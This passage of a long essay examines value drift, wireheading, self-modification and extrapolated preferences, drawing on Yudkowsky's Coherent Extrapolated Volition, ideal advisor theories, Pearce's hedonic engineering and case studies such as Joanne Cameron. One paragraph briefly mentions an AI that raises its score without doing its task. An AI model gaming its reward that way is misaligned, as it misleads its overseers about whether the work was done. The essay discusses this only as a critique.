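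That last reply seems right about how drift could continue, but it doesn't show that it would. The 50 per cent is a guess that depends mostly on whether something would still pull values back once people could edit their biology, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that. The scenario also requires people to keep approving changes that remove the old limits, and some would presumably object.

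### Addiction and goals that endorse themselves

Random drift doesn't tend in any particular direction, but some changes make further changes of the same kind more attractive. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe drug addiction as "a spiral of self-reinforcing self-modifications". Someone takes a first step through foolishness, error or preference, and is then never willing or able to turn back. In Redish's model, every dose raises the learned value of the next, which is one way this could happen.

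Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind able to edit itself will repair whatever it currently regards as a flaw, so it won't necessarily repair its own bad values. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined might just become more dangerous. They accept that many people grow kinder as they grow wiser, but attribute this to the particular motives those people already have.

Addiction doesn't always spiral to the end, though. The volunteers in Klausen's semaglutide trial drank heavily but had come to the clinic for help. The philosopher Peter Suber discusses such conflicts in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), an essay on machines that can rewrite their own code. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as the desire to drink, and second-order desires, which are desires about desires, such as wanting to stop wanting a drink. People whose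 desires conflict in this way usually know roughly what they should do but find it terribly hard. A mind that could edit itself, by contrast, might need years of study to find the right edit but would need no willpower to make it.

A mind that could remove its craving for alcohol still wouldn't do so unless its wish to quit was stronger than its wish to drink. If the craving was stronger, the mind might remove its guilt about drinking instead. Self-modification helps whichever desire is stronger at the time of the choice. Many drinkers resolve to quit in the morning and change their minds by evening. At present they can resolve to quit again the next day, but a precise enough tool could let them make one evening's decision permanent.

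A mind that keeps editing itself may eventually stop wanting to. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect most such minds to settle into a reflective equilibrium, where their core preferences change little or not at all. The mind then endorses its own goals, as a mind that desires enormous cheesecakes might endorse that desire. But stable goals aren't necessarily good ones, because they may depend on small accidents along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought on one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it later if something had interrupted them.

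They use curiosity as an example of what a mind might lose. Curiosity helps an animal find useful information. A mind that could calculate the value of information directly, and wasn't fond of being curious, might remove the impulse as obsolete. Humans tend to be fond of it, so an enhanced scientist would probably keep hers. But if an earlier upgrade happened to weaken that fondness, she might delete her curiosity as a sensible way to save resources and never miss it.

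### Whose values should judge a change

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an earlier problem similar to Gandhi's. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in a few years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses them. In middle age he does ask her to let him revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel that she is bound by her promise to the young man and that the older man cannot speak for him.

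Whether she should keep the promise depends partly on why her husband changed his mind. He may simply have come to enjoy the prospect of being rich, which is the kind of change the promise was meant to guard against. Or he may have learned that moneylenders took the land from peasants on the next estate within a year. The young socialist would have wanted to know that, but a promise that guards against drift can also prevent the older man from acting on what he has learned.

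The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be made by ordinary planning. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people something they can learn only by having it, and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Russell Blackford (2021) applies her idea to radical enhancement in *Destiny and Desire*, where he quotes her question about which preferences should count: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?" Paul suggests that people may choose such an experience to discover who they will become. That reason may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but it wouldn't suit the doctor, who wants to cure patients and has no wish to find out what it is like not to care about them.

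The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford discusses, accepts enhancement up to or near the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects anything far beyond that. He fears, for example, that people who stopped ageing would become terrified of accidents and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

Blackford thinks we have to choose by our present values, since we have no others. But those values usually include some openness to change. Most children want to grow up, even though they sense that adults care about different things. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's example of training to be a doctor. People who do this accept that the role will reshape their priorities, but they can watch working doctors and ask them questions first. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so choosing it is more like setting off on an open-ended trip to find oneself,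 with much higher risks. Blackford therefore recommends going through moderate enhancement first, then pausing to reassess.

This advice is sensible for discovering side effects, but Gandhi also took small steps, and he could have paused to reflect after every pill. The pauses would help only if somebody compared his current values with the ones he had before the first pill.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers another answer: assign weights to the values of past, present and future selves, and choose by the weighted average. When the surgeon offered to edit the doctor's goals, she scored ten years of research at 100 and ten edited years at 0, but her edited self would score the edited years at 500. If the two selves have equal weight, the edited years average 250 and she should accept. She should refuse only if the edited self has less than a fifth of the weight.

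That seems to reward the surgeon for creating someone who is easily pleased. Part of the trouble is that the method needs a scale for comparing the scores of different selves. If no self could score ten years above 100, equal weights would give the edited years only 50, and she would refuse. We might also give less weight to selves who hardly resemble the present one. This would help against the surgeon but less against the pills, since each Gandhi closely resembles the next.

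Suber is more willing to let the later self decide. He wrote about machines that have become persons, but expects people to face the same choices when their tools are precise enough. He imagines a mind that changes itself to pursue desire A and, as a side effect, comes to desire B. It then changes itself to pursue B and comes to desire C. Suber calls this "desire surfing", and sees no reason why it should ever stop or why the mind should avoid desires it once found abhorrent. But he thinks that if the mind freely chose every step, there is much less ground for condemning the outcome. Plenty of sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. Changing such a mind back against its will would be like "deprogramming" a Methodist who had converted to Islam.

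Suber makes two exceptions. Other people may intervene to prevent harm to themselves, so they may stop Gandhi if he becomes murderous. Consent may also be invalid if the new desire came from a botched operation, as when a mind tries to make itself less selfish and emerges willing to use violence for its own ends. Someone unsure of an edit could set it to expire automatically or test it on a backup.

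The doctor who lost her sympathy falls somewhere between Suber's convert and his botched operation. She consented to the ten upgrades but not to the change in her values. On Suber's account, her friends would have good reason to question the first upgrade that weakened her concern, but less reason to object to anything she later chose knowingly because she no longer cared. This seems to defer too much to her later choices, since she made them with motives she acquired by mistake.

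### When drift is growth

A person who prevented all drift would also miss any moral improvement that their present values couldn't recommend. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter observes that our evolved values conflict, and that most readers there would gladly lose one of them, our tendency to be most motivated when we have an enemy to fear and hate. Blackford adds that if our ancestors had foreseen where social change would lead, they might have prevented it. We might then still have many sexual taboos and reasons for going to war that few people now miss.

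Value lock-in means fixing present values so firmly that later people can't revise them. A Roman who cared about the future might have locked in slavery, which the economy of the time depended on. Like Gandhi after forty pills, he would not have been aware of a mistake. We have no particular reason to think our generation is the first with nothing left to learn about values, and an enhanced person with a very long life could keep a mistaken value for centuries.

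It is hard to write a rule that stops the bad changes and allows the good ones. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagined a chain of selves that begins with a man who wants to be more altruistic. The later selves extend their concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and finally to everything, including rocks. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by imagining an AI that asks which step is the first that should be forbidden, and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed about which step to choose. One chose the very first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. A third joked that he would need to be smarter to answer, and that the AI would then ask which ways of making him smarter were safe.

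One reader in the same discussion proposed allowing a change only if the present self would accept everything it led to. He acknowledged that under this rule a committed racist would never become anything else, so he suggested letting values move two or three steps beyond what the present self could accept and reviewing the limit later. Another reader compared people who object to the chain to an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because women might get them next. The man correctly predicts where the argument leads, but his horror at that outcome is not evidence against the argument.

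Gandhi took the pills for money, while the abolitionist changed his mind because he learned what slavery did to people. That is a real difference, even if neither man's earlier self would have liked the result. The doctor could base a fence on it by agreeing in advance to accept no further upgrade once her concern for patients had fallen, unless she could give reasons that convinced colleagues who had taken no upgrades. This rule would probably have stopped her well before the tenth upgrade. It would also block any improvement whose reasons only an upgraded mind could follow.

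## Shallow and deep preferences: predicting what a wiser self would want

The doctor's fence would let an upgrade change her values only if she could give reasons that convinced her colleagues. But her colleagues might be wrong, and a better test might be whether she would want the change if she were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known attempt to spell out such a test, suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky warned that he was still working out the details and might scrap the idea the following year, but many later discussions start from it.

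### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". Someone who gave Fred box A would be following his instructions without helping him.

Fred's decision differs from his volition because of a single fact he doesn't know. In other cases, knowing more facts wouldn't be enough. A person might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show them how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky calls this thinking faster, which for him includes thinking better.

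It is harder to predict what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Here the AI has used one of Fred's wishes to overrule another, which it did not have to do in the diamond example.

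The AI must also predict how people would change by living and arguing with one another, because people grow up among others. It then looks for wishes that many of them would share, which is the "coherent" part of the name. The strength and consistency of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong and consistent preference among 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. Fred also has a say in the method, because the AI checks whether he would want a particular desire counted before counting it.

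### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust a prediction of what a wiser self would want, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One measure, spread, is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can compute whether he will, his volition about bananas is spread out. Another, muddle, is how much the wish contradicts itself. Fred is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it, but would complain bitterly if he didn't get it.

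Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. The doctor who plays video games is at a short distance from her wish to do research. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to them, but only after long education and argument. For example, a wiser doctor might want to leave Huntington's disease research to work on clean water because it would save more lives. At a long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

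Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably advanced selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If a prediction has too much spread and muddle, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

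Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for human beings. A helpful friend shouldn't act on any extrapolation that the person would reject after hearing the argument, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. The neurologist who refused the German patient a higher voltage stayed roughly within this limit, since he explained his reasons and the man accepted them. Heath's attempt to give patient B-19 the desires he thought a healthy man should have illustrates why Yudkowsky wanted the limit.

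### Desires about desires

"Shallow preference" and "deep preference" have no settled definitions, and philosophers mostly use other terms. One of the closest theories is Harry Frankfurt's, from which Suber borrowed the idea of second-order desires. Frankfurt argued in a 1971 article that animals want things, but only people want to have some desires and not others.

Course notes from Pomona College discuss two of Frankfurt's characters. The unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. His will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants. The wanton has no such preference among his desires, so his will isn't free either.

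Calling first-order desires shallow and second-order desires deep fits the doctor who plays video games, but not Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes he ought to report his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and is ashamed of being too weak to do it. His opinion of his own motives comes from a slave-owning society, and his affection for Jim is the better guide.

Another difficulty is that brain surgery could change both orders of desire. Suppose a surgeon removed the doctor's desire to cure her patients and her desire to have that desire. Her first- and second-order desires would then agree. Frankfurt thought people could feel a lack of freedom when they realised that such agreement was "only a happy chance" and not their own doing, but the surgeon could remove that feeling too.

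### The fully informed adviser

Another group of theories defines a person's good as what they would want with full information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives examples of why actual desires aren't enough. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage is doomed. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

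Defenders of this approach include Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton in the twentieth. Murphy (1999) notes that they disagree about the details. Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. Of these three, only Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

In Railton's version, something can be good for a person even if their fully informed self has no desire to do it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares these theories with Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for them to look up the times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no desire to look. That version can still advise them to look. Rosati (1995) therefore calls such theories "Ideal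 Advisor" accounts.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that each person would have too many advisers. The doctor's informed self at 40 might recommend research, and her informed self at 70 might recommend more time with her children. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and averaging the advisers' views requires a rule for weighing them against each other.

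Sobel also doubts that one adviser could learn enough. He holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. After thirty years in a monastery, an adviser could hardly try a gambler's life with an open mind. To avoid that bias, the adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But an adviser who also remembered being a monk might recall the gambler's life very differently from how it felt to live it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

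His last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the original person would be better off dead. In an example with invented numbers, death scores 0, the doctor's present life scores 40 and her adviser's life scores 100. People tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so the adviser might see life at 40 as a loss of 60 and score it at −120. If the adviser still scores death at 0, because the dead feel no loss, death looks better.

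*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answers several of these objections with an idea from Bostrom. An AI could predict many versions of the doctor, at different ages and with different experiences, and let them vote and make trades like members of a parliament. This gives a rule for combining the advisers and requires no amnesia. However, no member would have lived every possible life, and if most possible lives would drive the doctor insane, most members chosen at random would be insane.

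A commenter on the essay, evidently Yudkowsky, answers the last objection by changing how the adviser values outcomes. Judging outcomes from the adviser's own position is a known source of inconsistent choices, so an AI should first convert those judgements into a single scale. The adviser would then see a rise from 40 to 50 as a gain for the doctor. Another reader suggested that such an adviser would rather raise the doctor to its own level than recommend her death.

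In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern objects that Sobel expects the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard that would rule out any serious method of making moral decisions. This seems a fair reply for practical purposes, since the doctor doesn't need an exact ranking of every possible life to know that she would regret spending hers on a switch.

### Would she listen to the adviser?

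Rosati's objections concern the relationship between the two selves. The philosopher Kurt Norlin (1995) explains them in a review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. A tactless man's adviser would need empathy to understand how much it hurts his friends when he points out their faults. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie simply because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

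The second is that the adviser may be impossible. Comparing licorice with peach ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensitivities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might be so changeable that it had no personality left on which to base a preference.

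Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests requiring only that the adviser know everything this person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them to have, so its advice is limited by what information it could reliably convey to them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati's further worry that these theories identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. He counts a person's ideals among their motives, so a tactless man who admires kindness would have some reason of his own to listen to the adviser.

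The philosopher David Enoch questions why anyone should correct desires. We replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, Enoch asks why we shouldn't use the wants they already have. Sobel had attacked the full-information version of this kind of theory, but in 2009 he defended the general approach. He answers that information makes a desire respond to what the option would really be like. For the same reason, people in a careful ice cream test would clean their palates between flavours.

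Sobel's answer works well when a person gains knowledge, but it gives much less support to changing the person who has the preferences. A clean palate helps people find out which ice cream they like, while surgery on their taste buds might give them a new favourite.

### How this differs from wireheading and drift

Fred's mistake about the boxes and the tactless man's indifference can both arise in an unaltered brain. In both cases, it is hard to know which of the person's preferences reflects what they truly want. Wireheading and value drift bypass or replace that preference, and they can happen even to someone who knows perfectly well which one it is.

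| | Shallow and deep preferences in conflict | Wireheading | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The person acts on a wish they would drop after learning more and reflecting well | The reward signal arrives without its normal causes | What the person cares about for its own sake changes without their having intended it |
| Can it happen with no change to the person's motives? | Yes | At first, but the signal soon trains new ones | No |
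| Would knowing one's deep preferences prevent it? | Often, if the person also has enough self-control | No | No |
| Would the person welcome help later? | Usually | Sometimes, between bouts | Rarely |
| What might help | Facts, time to think, a way to resist temptation | Control of the stimulation by somebody else | Comparison with earlier values, and a change that someone can reverse |

Before her first upgrade, the doctor had a deep preference for her patients to live, one that no further reflection would have changed. The depth of that preference didn't protect her, because the upgrades acted on the brain that held it. Another doctor's values might not drift at all, yet she could work for forty years on a disease she chose to please her father and never find out that she would rather have taught music.

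The same tool can also cause a problem for one person and solve one for another. For example, semaglutide might weaken the desire to drink both in a contented wine lover and in a drinker who wants to stop.

A shallow preference can lead to wireheading, as when someone accepts brain electrodes on the worst evening of their life. A person who edits their brain to match their deep preferences may also have guessed those preferences wrongly. Huckleberry Finn believed it was wrong to help Jim escape slavery, so if he had been able to delete his affection for Jim, he would have done it to become a better person.

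### The child who ate too many sweets

In practice, it can be hard to tell a discovery about one's values from a change in them. A child thinks it would be wonderful to eat a huge number of sweets, eats them, feels sick and no longer wants them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed this case online with a reader of his work. Byrnes held that the child's values changed, because the brainstem responded to the overeating by making sweets less attractive. He took the reader to believe that the child had been wrong about its own preferences and had corrected the mistake.

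The reader agreed with Byrnes about what the brain does, but thought there was more to say about whether the child should welcome the change. In the reader's view, the child's original wish was "ill-considered" rather than wrong, and the two accounts were compatible.

The test used earlier for the doctor's failed drug helps here. Suppose someone gives the child a harmless pill that prevents the sickness. If the child goes back to eating the sweets, it had only learned a fact about them, and its dislike of being sick was there all along. If it still can't bear the sight of them, its values have changed. Many adults can't face a food they ate just before catching a stomach bug, even when they know the food didn't cause the illness. Their brains have attached a dislike to the wrong thing, without teaching them anything about what they want.

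Most real children probably do some of both, so a discovery and a change can happen in the same afternoon. The difference still affects what we should do for them. The reader suspected that Byrnes saw the sickness as an obstacle that technology might remove, perhaps by letting people with uploaded brains eat sweets for ever. But if the child is learning from the sickness that sweets aren't worth such devotion, removing it would stop the child from learning that.

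Byrnes pictured the process that rewrites people's desires as a little demon. He was afraid to try tobacco to help him concentrate, in case the demon made him an addict, but he was happy for marriage and parenthood to change him. He also noted that without the demon he would care about nothing and would have died long ago. One reader had used nicotine without feeling very threatened, but found opioids so tempting that they avoided trying them again. The reader thought the danger was getting stuck between learning that a drug feels good and learning that chasing the feeling leads to ruin.

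Sweets are a mild example because the child gets sick the same day, while it is still easy to change course. By the time the harm of an addictive drug is obvious, the person may find it very hard to quit.

### When the wiser self has drifted

If someone would need a different brain to learn and reflect enough to reveal a deep preference, then a prediction of their wiser self must include whatever else the new brain would do. Suppose an AI predicts that the doctor won't care about her patients after her ten upgrades, and reports that indifference is her deep preference. Her wiser self's preferences were supposed to be the standard for detecting drift, but here the drift has changed them too.

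The danger is greater if the imagined self can edit its own motives. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or "self-modification ability" among its conditions. A predicted doctor with that ability could drift in every way a real one could.

The main reply is that the mind asking the question sets the standard. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* compares judging what is right with counting apples. A pill that makes someone count seven apples when there are six doesn't add an apple. Likewise, a pill that made Gandhi want to kill would not make killing right. When he says "right" today, he means what his present way of judging would approve if it had better information and made fewer mistakes. After taking the pill, he would be asking a different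 question.

On this view, an upgrade helps reveal the doctor's deep preferences only if it makes her better at judging the way she already does. The same article distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a pattern of rotating pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. To tell them apart, an AI would use standards that the person endorses now.

But the comparison with counting is only partly convincing. People agree on how to count apples and can check each other's results, while the doctor's way of judging values is much vaguer. Today she would call losing her sympathy a malfunction, but a slaveholder might say the same about gaining sympathy. Perhaps some slaveholders already care enough about truth and consistency for their own standards to condemn them, but others may not.

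The comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, gives a similar reply about heroin. He accepts that his heroin-addicted self would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want that craving to count as a reason to give it to him. He thinks the addict's life should be judged by his present values, which include how much he now cares whether his future selves get what they want. The realistic agent follows a similar rule when it refuses to rewrite its goals. He admits he hasn't worked out how an AI could represent someone's concern for their future selves without also adopting those selves' cravings.

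Another AI researcher would avoid consulting distant selves almost entirely. In his scheme, an AI collects the preferences that people have, or would have, in reasonable situations. It discards any that appear only after something like drugs or brain surgery, because people will endorse almost anything in the right circumstances. This would exclude the indifferent doctor's preferences. It would also exclude anything that only a much wiser doctor could have understood, unless her present self had asked to defer to such a person.

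Yudkowsky's original essay allows longer extrapolations but requires them to start from the present self. He points out that nobody can begin by asking what the made-up word "flongy" would mean to them if they were flongier. But a person can ask what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask that slightly wiser self the same question. Repeating this produces a chain of selves much like Gandhi's, in which each approves the next. As a safeguard, the AI keeps measuring the distance from the first self and gives later selves less weight as that distance grows.

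### The order of the arguments

Even if nobody alters the doctor's brain, her final values may depend on which arguments she hears first. Suppose she hears one argument that sympathy is an accident of evolution and a poor guide to what matters, and another that it is the best evidence we have of what matters. If she hears the argument against sympathy first and finds it convincing, she will discount the feelings that the other relies on. If she hears the argument for sympathy first, she may dismiss the other as a clever excuse for coldness. She is equally intelligent and well informed in both cases, but ends up with different values. Ten independent pairs of arguments like this would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final sets of values.

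The order of the steps may matter too. In a discussion called *CEV*, one participant warned that agreement becomes harder the further people extrapolate, and another suggested finding what people jointly want first and extrapolating afterwards. A single person with conflicting desires faces the same choice. The doctor might choose her children over her laboratory if she settles the conflict today, but choose the laboratory if she first spends ten years learning how close a cure is.

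One remedy is to vary the order, as Sobel recommends for tasting ice cream. An AI could predict the doctor's conclusions under thousands of different orders and see which conclusions recur. If 99 per cent of the orders led her to want her patients to live, she could be fairly confident that this was a deep preference. If she kept her sympathy in only half, Yudkowsky would call the result "spread", and his AI would leave the decision to her. He was also willing to let the AI try another order if the first gave no coherent answer, but not to search every possible order for one that did.

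Agreement across orders is reassuring only if the predictions don't share a bias. Ten upgrades that each weakened sympathy would produce an indifferent doctor in almost every order, so the AI would report very little spread in its predictions. Anyone using this remedy therefore still needs one of the earlier replies to decide which changes count as better judgement.

Joe Carlsmith draws a more sceptical conclusion in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had long thought that people should probably value whatever an idealised version of them would value. But he came to doubt that this gives a single authoritative answer, because of circularity, indeterminacy and a kind of passivity. People can certainly be wrong about how to get what they already value. Beyond that, he thinks they can choose how much authority to give different imagined selves, but they can't for ever try to copy the person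 they would become, because they also have to create that person.

The predictions can still be useful. If the doctor learned that nearly every wiser version of herself would give up her current line of research, she would have a strong reason to look for a flaw in it. But if only half of them loved their patients, she would have to choose which kind to become, and she could reasonably base that choice on the love she has for her patients now.

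## Redesigning the brain for lasting happiness

The doctor may be certain that she loves her patients and still wish she were happier. A death on the ward keeps her awake for a week, and she feels low on most ordinary days. She might want to change her mood without changing her aims. The philosopher David Pearce wants biotechnology to offer this to everyone, and eventually to animals too. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, a revision of a 1999 essay, complains that people who hear of this plan immediately think of a rat pressing a lever. He proposes to raise the hedonic set-point, so that people feel better on both good and bad days.

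### A higher set-point

The effects of good and bad news on mood both fade, which Pearce attributes to feedback in the brain. For example, a cell that is repeatedly stimulated reduces its number of receptors. He therefore regards drugs and electrodes as stopgaps and would prefer to change the genes that determine where mood settles. He cites twin studies in which genes account for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term wellbeing, but these studies don't identify which genes to change. Thousands of variants each have a small effect, and Pearce accepts that editing embryos for happiness is not imminent.

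He calls the goal "information-sensitive gradients of well-being", a phrase that *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* takes up. Life would still be better at some times than at others, and the difference would still guide what people did. Invented scores for the doctor's mood show how this differs from wireheading.

| Event | Now | Set-point raised by 7 | The same, if no mood can exceed 10 | Wireheading |
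|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies | −6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| An ordinary day | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| A patient recovers | 6 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Raising every score by 7 leaves the gaps between them unchanged, unlike wireheading, which removes them. The doctor would still feel 12 points better about a recovery than a death. The column with a limit of 10 shows a problem for Pearce. If there is a limit to how good a brain can feel, the gap between an ordinary day and a recovery shrinks from 4 to 1. She would still dread losing a patient, but curing one would hardly cheer her up. Because reward also trains what people want, years of such faintly rewarding successes might weaken her interest in research. A designer could instead compress her whole range of moods to fit between 1 and 10, which would shrink every gap by a quarter.

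Pearce would also target the brain systems behind liking rather than wanting, which he thinks drives the rats. He concedes that this could go wrong too, because increasing liking while abolishing wanting would produce a creature that felt wonderful and did nothing. He counts that as wireheading in the bad sense.

Some critics compare Pearce's plan to an AI that learns to raise its score without doing its task. He replies that the AI's designers chose the score as a stand-in for something else, whereas a creature's mood is its own evaluation of how it is doing, so there is no gap to exploit. This reply seems too quick, because the doctor's aim is for her patients to live, and her mood could stop tracking that aim whether or not anybody designed her mood. A better defence of his plan is that good and bad outcomes would still produce differences in mood, provided those differences survive.

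### A daily cycle of pleasures

In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez Emilsson (2016) accepts the term "wireheading", which Pearce rejects, and tries to design a version that people wouldn't regret. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great; slow, from opioids, massage or hugging someone you love; and spiritual, from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs.

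At present, using drugs to pursue fast or slow euphoria is self-defeating, because each dose works less well than the last and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. Electrodes seem to avoid this, but the user may never want to stop. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. Gómez Emilsson notes that many people get hooked on methamphetamine together with gambling, games or pornography, and spend tens of hours on one repetitive task.

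His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes the next kind easier to reach. Two imaginary friends, Leona and Link, wake up full of zest and work hard, turn creative and mystical in the afternoon, and sink into deep relaxation at night, which prepares them for another energetic morning. They never feel compelled to stay in one state. He also lists traits such people would need, including an accurate picture of their surroundings, the ability to leave any state of mind, and something useful to offer other people.

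The cycle might well prevent a person from getting stuck on one pleasure, but it runs on a schedule. If the doctor had this brain, she would wake up thrilled whether or not a patient had died overnight, unless the designers also made her mood respond to events. Pearce's plan includes that response, so it is further from wireheading than the cycle alone.

### Can very happy people keep ordinary aims?

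Pearce argues that the happiest people alive already combine high mood with clear thinking, friendships and varied motives, which would prove that the combination is possible. Most readers will know somebody like this, but he cites no study. Happy people may be happy because they have work and friends they care about, so even a large survey of them wouldn't show that someone whose mood rose for no reason would keep caring about such things.

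He also points to people with severe depression who regain their interest in work and relationships after doctors stimulate a brain region called area 25. These patients started far below an ordinary mood, so their recovery, though encouraging, doesn't show what would happen to a healthy person whose mood rose far above it.

A retired teacher in Scotland provides a closer test, because her calm seems to have a genetic cause. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 66 she had a normally very painful thumb operation at a hospital in Inverness and afterwards needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. Forbes' *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* (2023) names her as Joanne Cameron. She lacks part of a stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT and carries a common variant that weakens a neighbouring gene, FAAH. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down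 anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people.

Cameron scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety test and 0 on a depression test. Habib and colleagues call her talkative, happy and optimistic. She said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Yet she had a career, married and brought up two children, so having very little fear didn't leave her idle.

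It did leave her with scars. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, and she felt no pain from a hip so badly worn that surgeons replaced it. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences. LuBio's *FAAH-OUT* adds that she has never felt the "adrenaline rush" other people talk about. Pearce wants to keep the information that bad feelings carry, but Cameron has lost some of it.

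She is also only one person. The questionnaires look for illness, so a score of zero doesn't distinguish bliss from ordinary calm, and nobody measured how strongly she pursues her goals. Doctors found her because she felt no pain, not because she seemed happy or successful, which makes her case better evidence. But she was born with this chemistry, so her case can't show whether an adult who acquired it would keep their earlier aims.

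Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, copied Cameron's deletion in human kidney cells, which cut FAAH activity by about half, and compared her skin cells with those of four healthy people. These experiments strengthen the explanation for her unusual chemistry, but they can't establish that the deletion made her cheerful. No one has reproduced her condition with a drug. Companies have developed many FAAH blockers, but none has entered routine medical use. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

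### Pleasure without a device

Some Buddhist meditators train themselves to enter jhanas, a series of eight states of deep concentration, several of them intensely joyful. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) examines one of these meditators, a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice over 17 years. He compared the first jhana to continuous orgasms and the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted.

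The scanner couldn't record the first jhana because his head moved too much. In the second, activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Areas for sight, hearing and movement became quieter, so he probably wasn't replaying a happy memory or rocking himself into a trance. The rise was only moderate, but Hagerty and colleagues suggest that it felt so strong because much of the rest of his brain had gone quiet.

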